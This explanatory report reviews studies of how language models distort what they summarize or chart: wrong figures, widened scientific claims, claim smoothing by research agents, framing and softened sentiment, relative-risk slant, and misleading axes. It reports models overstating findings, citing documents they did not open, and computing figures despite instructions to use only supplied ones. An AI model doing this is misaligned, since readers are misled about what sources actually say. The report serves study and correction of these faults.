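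A second test gave a similar result, though. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, includes a section in which models must base their answers on a supplied document. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, each give or take about two points. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score on the benchmark and beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 13 points at recalling facts from memory, but it scored about five points lower at keeping to the document.

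A model's general strength is therefore a poor guide to how faithfully it summarizes, at least among the models of late 2025. The failure rates on the two tests, 3% to 14% on one and 26% to 31% for these three models on the other, are not comparable because the tests use different tasks and scoring. The leading models on both tests have since been replaced, and their successors have to be tested again because the rankings change so much between versions.

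### The European study of news answers

One of the largest recent studies of AI and news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), tested answers to questions about current affairs rather than summaries. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists judged more than 3,000 answers.

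In their full report, the EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was missing, misleading or wrong attribution, which affected 31% of answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems of this kind in 72% of its answers, while each of the other assistants had them in less than 25%. EBU (2025) reported in its press release that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information.

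The study tested how assistants answered questions using sources they had to find themselves, not how they summarized a supplied text. An answer could therefore be wrong because it faithfully repeated an outdated page. The published results also didn't separate wrong numbers from other accuracy errors. Neither the 45% nor the 20% can be used as the rate at which AI distorts a document it is given.

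The assistants had improved during 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, compared the results with a BBC study from that February and found that the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% for questions about BBC news. According to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* from DW, the German broadcaster that took part, the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No 2026 round appears to have followed so far.

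### Computing the figures first

The main remedy for wrong arithmetic is to have a short program do the calculations instead of the language model. The program reads the table, calculates every change and ratio, and writes each as a labeled note, such as "Revenue, Q2 2026: $45.0 million, down 10.0% from Q2 2025". The model then writes its summary from the notes and copies the numbers. For the invented company, this removes the 11.1% error. It also makes the model less likely to drop a sign or unit, because the note has "down" and "million" next to the figures.

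*Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chandaliya, 2026) describes an early version of its system, built in 2023. Python code turned each day's share price into a sentence that included the percentage change, and an older OpenAI model summarized the sentences. Chandaliya reports no invented figures for any of six companies. However, one of the printed summaries ends with an overall rise of 4.49% over several days and an average rise in trading volume. The template supplied only daily changes, so the model apparently calculated these figures itself, even though its instructions were to use only the calculations given.

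A second program can catch that. In Rajpurohit and colleagues' system, code compares every number in the draft with the notes and rejects the draft if any number isn't there. The model then gets one more attempt. If that fails too, the system fills in a fixed template from the notes, so every number that reaches the reader comes from code.

A correctly calculated number can still describe the wrong company. On November 6, 2026, the researchers asked their system how the revenue and margins of the chipmaker NVIDIA had changed in the last quarter. It answered that revenue was $7.10 billion, up 7.6% from the quarter before. The arithmetic was right and every figure passed the check, but the figures came from a file of sample data about AMD, a competitor. The answer also left out the margins, which the code had never calculated. When asked about Alphabet, Google's parent company, the system gave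 AMD's figures again. The system was a prototype, and the researchers knew it still read from the sample file. But the check could not have caught the mistake in a finished system either, because it didn't test which company a number belonged to.

The check has the same weakness in the example of the invented company. A program that calculates both changes will put −10% in one note and +12.5% in another. If the model then writes "revenue was 12.5% higher than a year earlier", the sentence passes because 12.5% is in the notes, even though it belongs to the other comparison. To prevent this, the check has to compare the row, period and unit as well as the digits. It is simpler to have code write the whole sentence that contains the key quantity and let the model write the rest of the summary.

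Neither precaution helps if the notes are wrong, so the final check should be against the original record. Rajpurohit and colleagues took 60 passages from company filings, changed one figure in each by 18% to 27%, and had Mistral-7B answer questions from the altered text. Checking its wrong answers against the altered passage caught 35% of them, while checking against the original caught 77%. The remaining 23% got through because each gave a figure that was in the original passage but did not answer the question.

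## Summaries that widen or slant a finding

A summary can copy every figure correctly and still claim more than its source does, as the British press releases often did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language models do the same. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models: 4,300 summarized the abstracts of 200 scientific papers, and 600 summarized full medical articles. Half of the abstracts came from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from multidisciplinary science journals such as *Nature*.

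The researchers called a conclusion restricted if it only described what happened in the study, and generalized if it had at least one of three markers:

- A generic, meaning a statement about a whole category with no word such as "some" or "75%" to limit it. "Parental warmth is protective" is an example.
- The present tense, as when "the treatment was effective" becomes "the treatment is effective".
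- A recommendation, such as "doctors should offer the treatment", where the source only described a result.

Two researchers classified every text. A third, who didn't know which texts came from models, classified 100 of them and mostly agreed.

One of the abstracts reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The list below starts with its conclusion and widens it one step at a time. A model wrote step 5, and the other steps are invented to illustrate the progression.

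1. A weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index.
2. Without the dose and the period: "Dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes."
3. Without the comparison: "Dulaglutide was effective in young people with type 2 diabetes."
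4. In the present tense: "Dulaglutide is effective in young people with type 2 diabetes."
5. As summarized by LLaMA 3.3, an open model from Meta: dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.
6. As a recommendation, which the model did not make: "Young people with type 2 diabetes should take dulaglutide."

By step 5, readers can no longer tell how much of the drug the patients took, for how long, or what the researchers compared it with. The summary also includes a claim that the drug is safe, which is not in the abstract's conclusion.

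### Rates by model and by request

Peters and Chin-Yee tested six newer models on the 100 medical abstracts in March 2025. Twenty of those abstracts already had a generalized conclusion, which left 80 that a model could widen. The table shows how many of those 80 each model widened under three prompts. One prompt just asked for a summary, one added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and one told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

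| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 | 57 of 80 | 73 of 80 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

In the study's best-known result, the three worst models overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. Those percentages are out of all 100 abstracts, and summaries that narrowed a claim offset some that widened one. Among the 80 abstracts whose claims could be widened, the highest rate was 91%.

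At the other extreme, Claude 2, an older model, produced 19 generalized summaries from the same 100 abstracts, of which 20 were themselves generalized. The researchers found no significant difference from the abstracts for any Claude model, but this is weak evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't overgeneralize. Forty of its 100 summaries were generalized, compared with 41 for ChatGPT-4.5. Its p-value was 0.064, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and ChatGPT-4.5's was 0.047, just below it. So of the two, only ChatGPT-4.5 was counted among the six models that overgeneralized.

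*NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors, had published expert summaries of the same 100 full articles, and these did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized. The models' odds of generalizing were 4.85 times the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). That figure combines GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote 400 of the 600 summaries, with ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. For DeepSeek alone, the odds ratio was about 29. The comparison included no Claude models, so it doesn't show whether the more cautious models match experts.

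The paper describes the models as nearly five times "more likely" to generalize than the experts. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* used similar wording for the public. But the figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which does not mean that the models generalized five times as often. If experts had generalized in 40% of their summaries, that ratio would put the models at 76%, less than twice as often. The gap between the two measures is even wider for LLaMA 3.3 on the abstracts, where the odds ratio was 39 but the share of generalized texts rose 4.5-fold, from 20% to 89%.

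The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0, where the output is most predictable, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Programmers can choose this setting, but people who use a chatbot through its website usually can't.

### Why asking for accuracy may backfire

Asking for accuracy raised the odds of a generalized conclusion across the models by a factor of 1.90 compared with the simple request (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek went from 29 widened conclusions to 67. Of the six models that received all three requests, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved.

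Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a similarity to people who think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they did not test the idea. Longer summaries could also explain the result. A summary counted as generalized if even one of its claims about results was generalized, so if the request led models to write more, the count would rise even if each sentence was as careful as before. The statistical analysis did not adjust for length. The safest conclusion is that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies does not protect against this kind of error.

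### Is a change of tense an exaggeration?

Scientists often report established findings in the present tense, so a model that changes "reduced" to "reduces" may only be following convention. This objection matters because tense effectively decided the score for the four older models. The researchers counted each marker separately for those models, and in all eight combinations of model and request, the number of widened summaries is identical to the number that moved from the past tense to the present. This is probably because generics and most recommendations are in the present tense anyway.

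Some of the changes were therefore trivial, but they count the same as serious ones, as one overgeneralization each. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer but kept the patients, the comparison and the outcome. ChatGPT-4o made a more serious change to a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. The abstract linked each healthy habit to a lower risk of later diabetes, but ChatGPT-4o wrote that each one "significantly lowers the risk", which turns a correlation into a cause.

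The measure can miss losses too. Steps 2 and 3 in the dulaglutide example would count as restricted because they stay in the past tense, although they drop the dose, the period and the comparison. To catch those losses, a scorer needs the form for the key quantity, with a field for each.

Another difficulty is that many sources already generalize. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 (54%) had a generalized conclusion, including 88 of the 100 from science journals but only 20 medical ones. By this measure, a model can hardly widen these conclusions further, even if it exaggerates them.

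In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a blog post about the study, Grawitch objects to using the abstract as the baseline. An abstract is one of the most cautious parts of a paper, while the discussion section explains what the results might mean beyond the study. Readers expect a summary to explain some of this too, so a departure from the abstract may be a reasonable inference. On this view, the study measured how closely models keep to a text, but it can't distinguish ordinary interpretation from exaggeration.

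Peters and Chin-Yee largely accept that description of their method. They didn't judge whether any generalization was warranted, and they agree that science needs generalizations. But someone who asks only for a summary wants to know what the source claims, and its authors may have avoided a broader claim because their evidence was too weak. This is a good reason to use the measure as a test of faithfulness, but it doesn't support Utrecht University's statement that the models produced "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, because the study didn't test accuracy.

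A faithful summary does not protect readers from a slanted source. Spin is the practice of making a trial's results sound better than they were. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) cites an experiment in which clinicians and researchers were more likely to rate a cancer treatment as beneficial when the trial's abstract contained spin, even though the trial's main result was not statistically significant. A model that reproduced such an abstract perfectly would pass Peters and Chin-Yee's test.

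### How people and models read "reduces"

Whether the change of tense matters depends partly on how readers understand it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed research conclusions in three forms to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees. One form was a generic, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", one was in the past tense, and one was hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, from 1 for only the people studied to 5 for everyone. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each produced 50 sets of ratings for the same conclusions.

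Across all groups, past-tense conclusions ("reduced") scored 0.36 points lower than generic ones ("reduces") for how widely they applied, and hedged conclusions scored 0.30 points lower. Past-tense conclusions also seemed slightly more credible, by 0.05 points. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" therefore modestly changes the message.

Laypeople interpreted generics more broadly than scientists did, and the two models interpreted them even more broadly. The table shows how far each group's ratings of generics were above or below those of laypeople.

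| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist who writes "statins reduce risk" may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands. Using the past tense may not fully solve the problem, because when the tense changed, psychologists lowered their ratings about half a point more than laypeople did. An earlier experiment with laypeople, cited by Peters and colleagues, found that tense made no difference to how widely readers thought a claim applied. Stating the population is probably safer than relying on a verb to convey it.

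The people and models also chose the best wording for a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the people, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek mostly chose "suggests", as people did, although it had given generics the broadest reading of all. A model's rating of a sentence therefore doesn't reliably predict which wording it will recommend, let alone what it will write in a summary. Also, 50 responses from one model are not equivalent to responses from 50 independent readers.

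### Research reports from the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 summary experiment on models released since. Grawitch tried its three requests on only one text, the paper that reported the experiment, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear.

The closest recent test, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), examined seven systems that search for documents and combine them into longer reports with citations. It defines smoothing as drawing a conclusion stronger or broader than the cited documents support. For each main conclusion, one program collected supporting evidence from those documents, and another looked for exceptions and counterevidence. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers regard a score of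 3 or more as materially misleading.

On the largest of four sets of questions, 27% of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The shares scoring 4 or 5 were 2%, 4% and 35%, respectively. One conclusion said that a training method "fundamentally resolves" a problem, although the cited evidence showed that the method only reduced it. The systems smoothed more when asked which of two approaches was more promising, because they tended to drop qualifications to justify a choice.

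The exact percentages may be unreliable, because a person who rescored a sample gave 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the model had put in that range. Still, the ranking is a reason to avoid fixed advice about which model to use. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude in 2025 because it widened claims least, but in this test both Claude models smoothed about twice as many conclusions as the two OpenAI models. The tasks and measures differ, so the reversal doesn't show that Claude has become worse.

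One cause was that the systems rarely read what they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest they relied on search results, which may leave out a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues then supplied the full documents, added instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or did both. This is how the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more changed:

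| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions helped here, whereas the 2025 request for accuracy backfired. Both sets of models had the text they were summarizing, so access to it can't explain the difference. The newer models may follow such instructions better, or specifying what accuracy requires may work better than just forbidding inaccuracies. Because the effect has gone in both directions, it's worth comparing outputs with and without such an instruction.

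### Slanted news and softened reviews

Framing is the emphasis or evaluative slant given to facts, and it can change even when the scope doesn't. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example from summaries of BBC articles. The human summary reported a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A model's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both fit the facts, but the model's version adds a negative judgment and leaves out which animals were involved.

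Pastorino and Moosavi collected 15,499 such summaries from 27 models. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each was framed, meaning that it presented events through an identifiable interpretation. Experts labeled 320 of the summaries to check the votes. They agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts, and judged 16.3% of the supposedly unframed summaries to be framed after all. The researchers used these figures to correct each model's rate. If the vote labels a share *p* of its summaries as framed, then

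corrected rate = 0.778 × *p* + 0.163 × (1 − *p*).

The corrected rate must therefore lie between 16.3% and 77.8%, even for a model that never frames anything. Human summaries had a corrected rate of 31% on health and science and about 53% on politics. Large models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often had higher rates than humans, and nearly all of them did on politics. Smaller models often had lower rates, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation.

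This is moderate evidence that the large models of that period framed news more than BBC journalists did. The correction was based only on models' summaries, so it may not work for the human-written ones. Framed texts were also longer than unframed ones, averaging 147 words against 83. The labels describe only the summary, so they don't show whether the slant came from the model or the article.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, did compare each summary with its source. Four models, all now outdated, summarized 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews, and another model classified every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The classification changed in 22% of cases on average. Adding up the changes by direction shows that the summaries toned their sources down more often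 than up:

| Model | Interviews: toward neutral / away from it | Reviews: toward neutral / away from it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.1% / 11.5% | 11.3% / 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.2% / 10.6% | 9.5% / 2.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2% / 9.7% | 9.9% / 2.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 15.5% / 9.9% | 28.1% / 2.4% |

Most of the softened reviews had been positive, while most of the softened interviews had been negative. Complete reversals, such as from positive to negative, occurred in under 1% of interviews and 2% to 4% of reviews.

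The imbalance in reviews may partly reflect the sources, since people who review a product usually have an opinion of it, and a review that is already neutral can't become more so. Errors by the classifying model would also count as changes. Even so, these results show that models don't always exaggerate. Softening can mislead too, as when a summary turns a furious complaint about a dangerous product into mild dissatisfaction.

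Alessa and colleagues also found a smaller slant, toward the beginning of the source. In 4% to 8% of cases, the summary resembled the first third of its source clearly more than the middle third. If a review opened with praise and got to the defects later, such a summary would be too favorable.

The models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study also narrowed some findings. With the simple request, Claude 2 narrowed 13 of the 108 generalized abstracts and widened 10 of the 92 restricted ones, so its errors were almost evenly split. GPT-4 Turbo narrowed 8 and widened 41.

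### A slant made of true numbers

A summary with none of Peters and Chin-Yee's three markers can still slant a finding if it gives the relative risk without the absolute risks. One such summary of the stroke trial is: "In adults aged 60 to 75, the drug halved the risk of stroke over five years." Another true summary makes the same benefit sound negligible: "99.9% of people on the drug avoided a stroke, compared with 99.8% on the placebo."

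The slant is strongest when a writer gives benefits as relative changes and harms as absolute changes, or the reverse. Suppose the drug also raised serious bleeds from 10 to 20 per 10,000 people, causing one bleed for every stroke it prevented. A writer could still report that it "halved the risk of stroke and raised the risk of serious bleeding by only 0.1 percentage points". A critic could instead report that it "doubled the risk of serious bleeding and cut strokes by only 0.1 percentage points".

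Stating a benefit in relative rather than absolute terms can have a large effect on decisions. Farmer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when they read its benefit as a relative reduction, but only 15% when they read the same benefit in absolute terms. In another study, 94% of doctors agreed that a drug was effective when they saw the relative reduction in deaths, and 68% when they saw the absolute reduction.

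Giving the starting risk alongside a relative reduction is not enough to make the absolute benefit clear. In the first of those studies, patients given both figures could have calculated the benefit, but only 28% identified it correctly. A summary should therefore state the risks with and without the treatment, using the same denominator, as in "2 in 1,000 on the placebo and 1 in 1,000 on the drug".

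No published test appears to measure how often AI summaries of trials give a relative risk without the absolute risks, though some research comes close. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) examines how chatbots interpret words for medical risk, such as "rare" and "common". *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* examines whether chatbots follow guidelines for communicating health information when laypeople ask about screening, which is a different task from summarizing a trial they are given.

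Researchers could easily run the missing test by giving a model a set of trial reports, asking for short summaries, and counting those that state a relative reduction without both absolute risks. Some of the reports should give both risks in the abstract, and others only in a table. Comparing the two groups would show whether the model leaves out absolute risks that the abstract gives, or only repeats the abstract's omission.

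## Charts drawn from correct data that still mislead

A language model usually makes a chart by writing a short program. The program reads the table, selects some rows and columns, and passes them to a plotting library, a set of ready-made drawing functions such as Matplotlib for the programming language Python. For the stroke trial, the core of the program could be two lines:

```
plt.bar(["Placebo", "Drug"], [0.2, 0.1])
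plt.ylim(0.08, 0.21)
```

The first line contains the two risks in percent, and both are correct. The second sets the range of the vertical axis, which makes the placebo bar six times as tall as the drug bar.

A chart can also go wrong without such a command. Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, asked models to chart tables from Statistics Netherlands. One request was for a chart of newborn boys and girls by region in the Caribbean Netherlands. Llama 3.1 grouped the births by year instead and drew the two sets of bars in the same place, so the boys' bars were hidden wherever they were shorter than the girls'.

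### The lie factor

The statistician Edward Tufte proposed the lie factor, the effect as drawn divided by the effect in the data, in the 1980s. The size of an effect is the change as a percentage of the starting value. In the trial's chart, the bars rise 0.12 and 0.02 above the start of the axis. Going from the drug to the placebo,

- the effect as drawn is (0.12 − 0.02) ÷ 0.02 = 500%,
- the effect in the data is (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ 0.10 = 100%,
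- and the lie factor is 500 ÷ 100 = 5.

There is a shortcut for bar charts. If the starting value is *a*, the other value is *b* and the axis begins at *t*, the effect as drawn is (*b* − *a*) ÷ (*a* − *t*) and the effect in the data is (*b* − *a*) ÷ *a*. Dividing one by the other cancels *b* − *a* and leaves

lie factor = *a* ÷ (*a* − *t*).

*Truncating the Y-Axis*, by Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, reproduces a Fox News chart of a US tax rate that would rise from 35% to 39.6%. The chart's y-axis starts at 34%, so its lie factor is 35 ÷ (35 − 34) = 35.

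The lie factor depends on which bar is the starting point. From the placebo to the drug, the trial's chart shows a fall of 83% where the data show 50%, so the lie factor is only 1.67. Starting from either bar is correct, so anyone who scores charts has to choose the starting point and the tolerance in advance.

If the axis of the trial's chart starts at zero, the lie factor is 1 when calculated in either direction. But the chart then has the same weakness as the sentence "the drug halves the risk of stroke", because only readers who study the axis learn how low both risks are.

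### Where the measure fails

The lie factor works for bars because a bar's length stands for its value. A line chart shows values by position and change by slope. Making the chart narrower and taller steepens the line, but the lie factor stays the same because every height grows in the same proportion.

The measure also needs a meaningful zero. A temperature rise from 57 to 58.5 degrees Fahrenheit is an increase of 2.6%, but the same rise in Celsius, from 13.9 to 14.7 degrees, is 6%. Starting a temperature chart at zero can mislead. Correll and colleagues reproduce a chart of global average temperature, tweeted by the magazine *National Review*, with an axis from −10 to 110 degrees Fahrenheit. A rise of 1.5 degrees takes up about 1% of that axis, so a century of warming looks like a flat line.

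On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios. If the axis starts at 1, bars for 100 and 1,000 have heights in the ratio 2 to 3, a lie factor of about 0.06. Yet a logarithmic scale can be the best way to show something that doubles every week, provided readers notice that the scale is logarithmic. *Misinformed by Visualization* (Lo, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) cites logarithmic scales and flat maps of the Earth as legitimate exceptions to Tufte's rule.

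When a chart shows values as areas, its lie factor depends on what the scorer measures. If a circle for a value of 2 is twice as wide as a circle for a value of 1, its area is four times as large, so the lie factor is 1 by width and 3 by area. Making the areas proportional to the values doesn't fully solve the problem, because people underestimate differences in area. Lo and colleagues give the usual approximation, in which perceived size grows as the area to the power of 0.7, so a circle with twice the area looks only about 1.6 times as large.

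The lie factor compares a drawing only with the data it shows, so a chart of three carefully chosen months can have a lie factor of 1 and still mislead.

### The main misleading design choices

The table applies the main design choices to the stroke trial and to the invented company from the section on summaries. The company's revenue was $50 million in the second quarter of 2025, $40 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $45 million in the second.

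| Design choice | Example | What readers misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Cut axis | Bars for 0.2% and 0.1% on an axis that starts at 0.08% | The size of the difference, which looks sixfold |
| Unsuitable range | The same bars on an axis from 0 to 100% | Whether the risks differ at all, since both look like zero |
| Inverted axis | Revenue with the highest values at the bottom | The direction of change |
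| Dual axes | Revenue on the left axis, net profit on the right | How closely the two move together |
| Area | A circle twice as wide for twice the revenue | The ratio, which looks larger than two |
| 3D effect | A pie chart seen at an angle | The slices at the front, which look too large |
| Disordered categories | Quarters in alphabetical order | The trend |
| Selected time window | Only the two quarters of 2026 | Whether revenue is rising or falling over the year |
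| Overstated title | "Drug prevents strokes" above accurate bars | The strength of the evidence, since chance could explain the gap |

Dual axes can make two series look almost identical. The company's net profit went from $5 million to $2 million and then to $3.6 million. If the revenue axis runs from 40 to 50 and the profit axis from 2 to 5, both lines start at the top, drop to the bottom and climb about halfway back, even though profit fell by 60% in the first step and revenue by only 20%. Different axis ranges would separate the lines.

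A programming error can put a chart's data in the wrong order. If the program treats "Q2 2025" as text, it may sort the quarters alphabetically as Q1 2026, Q2 2025, Q2 2026. Revenue then seems to rise from 40 to 50 and slip to 45, when it actually fell from 50 to 40 and then recovered to 45. Suleymanli and colleagues often saw axes disordered this way, because the Dutch tables store periods as text.

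Some charts show correct values but leave out information needed to interpret them. A map may color regions by number of cases without dividing by population, or a chart may show averages without error bars to indicate uncertainty. Both problems are in the taxonomy by Lo and colleagues, which sorts 74 types of problem into 12 categories. The categories follow the stages of making and reading a chart, from choosing the data to designing, drawing, seeing and interpreting the chart.

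The taxonomy is based on an internet search for charts that people had called misleading or deceptive. Of 1,979 suitable charts, 1,143 had at least one problem. Truncated axes were the most common, followed by 3D effects and missing titles, then dual axes. This ranking depends on what people notice and share, so it doesn't measure how common each problem is among charts in general. For example, 11 of the 19 inverted axes were in copies of one notorious chart of gun deaths in Florida.

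### Charts that break no rule

In *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (2023), Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues examined 9,958 Twitter posts from 2020 and 2021 that contained charts about COVID-19, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Only 12% of the posts had a chart that broke a common design rule, and 1.2% had a truncated axis.

Among the posts, 1,539 argued for an opinion, such as that lockdowns were unnecessary, and the study found reasoning errors in 84% of these. About 45% inferred a cause that the chart could not establish, 37% picked data that suited the argument, and 29% judged the numbers against an arbitrary threshold. Only ten posts misread the chart itself. Charts in posts with reasoning errors broke design rules slightly less often than charts in other posts (11% versus 13%), but the difference could be due to chance.

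One post compared American COVID-19 cases from early July to mid-August in 2020 and 2021, and concluded that vaccination had failed because cases were higher in August 2021. Both curves were accurate, but the chosen weeks left out the sharp fall in cases earlier in 2021, as the vaccines reached the public. Another post showed COVID-19 as a small slice of a pie chart and argued that the disease was not a major concern because it caused "only" one death in 23.

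Cut axes may still mislead readers despite these results. Lisnic and colleagues counted a chart as misleading if the person who posted it drew a faulty conclusion, so they could not tell what other readers concluded from it. They had first tried a more direct measure, having four people rate 400 posts for deceptiveness, but the raters agreed too little for the ratings to be usable. Also, 55% of the charts were screenshots from news outlets, official websites and data sites, where professionals had probably chosen the axes, so a model that writes a new chart for each request may break design rules more often.

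The study matters for AI-made charts mainly because checking a chart's design does not reveal the most common faults. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) provides a collection of charts for training and testing automatic detectors, but it deliberately leaves out charts that mislead only when paired with a particular claim. A detector that scored perfectly on its 12 types of flaw could still miss the problem with the vaccination chart.

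### Experiments on human readers

*How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (Pandey, Rall and colleagues, 2015) reports the first well-known experiment on these distortions, using four deceptive charts and participants recruited online. A short course commentary with the same title lists the techniques as a cut axis, an inverted axis, quantities shown as areas, and a line chart with altered proportions. The inverted axis reverses the chart's message, while the other three exaggerate or understate it. According to the commentary, the altered line chart misled people most. If so, the strongest effect came from a distortion that the lie factor does not detect.

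In Correll and colleagues' first experiment on cut axes, 40 people each rated 48 simple bar or line charts from 1 to 5 for how different the values looked or how quickly they seemed to change. The axis started at 0%, 25% or 50%. Starting at 25% instead of 0% raised the ratings by 0.36 points on average, and starting at 50% raised them further. The experiment found no significant difference between bars and lines, although designers often say that only bar charts need to start at zero.

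The second experiment tested whether a visible warning helps. Another 32 people saw ordinary bars, bars with a break drawn across them, and bars that faded out toward the bottom. The warnings did not significantly change the ratings. In the third experiment, 25 people had to read off the values of the first and last bars before rating the difference, and cut axes still made differences seem larger. The distortion therefore comes at least partly from the look of the chart, even when readers know the numbers. In a separate test of chart reading, 78% of the people in each of the first two experiments correctly answered a question about a cut axis.

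The samples were small, and the charts had no subject, so readers had no background knowledge to draw on. Someone who knows what a one-point change in unemployment means might be harder to mislead about it. The warnings may also have helped a little. Still, a note that the axis does not start at zero is not enough to stop a chart from misleading people. *To Cut or Not To Cut?* (Long and Kay, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which even teaching people about cut axes beforehand did not remove the effect.

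Long and Kay's experiment gave a result more favorable to cut axes, because it measured accuracy instead of impressions. Participants saw bar charts of monthly profits in two years and compared or estimated either the differences between the years or the relative changes. Cutting the axis had little or no effect on judgments of differences. It was very likely to impair judgments of relative change, but only when it reversed the order of those changes as they appeared on the chart.

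Suppose profits rose from 60 to 90 in April and from 50 to 70 in May. April had the larger relative increase, 50% against 40%. With the axis cut at 40, April's bars are 20 and 50 units tall and May's are 10 and 30. April's second bar is now 2.5 times as tall as its first, while May's is three times as tall, so May seems to have grown faster. The order flips at the point where both months show the same ratio, which here is an axis that starts at 30:

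(90 − 30) ÷ (60 − 30) = (70 − 30) ÷ (50 − 30) = 2

An axis that starts below 30 exaggerates both increases but keeps April ahead.

The two studies are compatible, because a reader can correctly work out that two bars differ by 0.1 percentage points and still feel that the difference is large. That feeling may matter more than the correct reading when the 65-year-old decides about the stroke drug.

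Two sets of test questions give an idea of how far misleading charts can lower accuracy. Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, whose own experiments are mostly about models, report the results for human readers:

| Test | Sound charts | Misleading charts |
|---|---|---|
| CALVI | 80% correct | 39% correct |
| CHARTOM | 89% | 49% |

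CHARTOM is the better comparison because it asks each question about two charts, one misleading and one sound. CALVI uses different questions for its 45 misleading and 15 sound charts, so some of the accuracy gap between them could come from harder questions about the misleading charts. Both tests ask questions that target the chart's flaw, so they probably overstate how much a typical flawed chart misleads a typical reader. Accuracy also depends heavily on the type of flaw. In CHARTOM, people answered 16% of questions correctly when the chart had dual axes, but 92% when it showed quantities as areas.

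### How often models choose these designs

Models can produce misleading charts without changing the underlying data. In a controlled study reported in *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026), such charts lowered human readers' accuracy. These findings do not establish how often ordinary requests lead to such charts.

No published test appears to measure how often models truncate an axis or make another misleading choice without being asked to, or how asking only for an "impactful" chart affects this. The closest is a study by Suleymanli and colleagues, who put 25 requests to eight models and scored each chart on 22 yes-or-no questions, eight of them about its appearance. They say a common flaw was a vertical axis that did not start at zero, which exaggerated small fluctuations, but they don't report how often it occurred.

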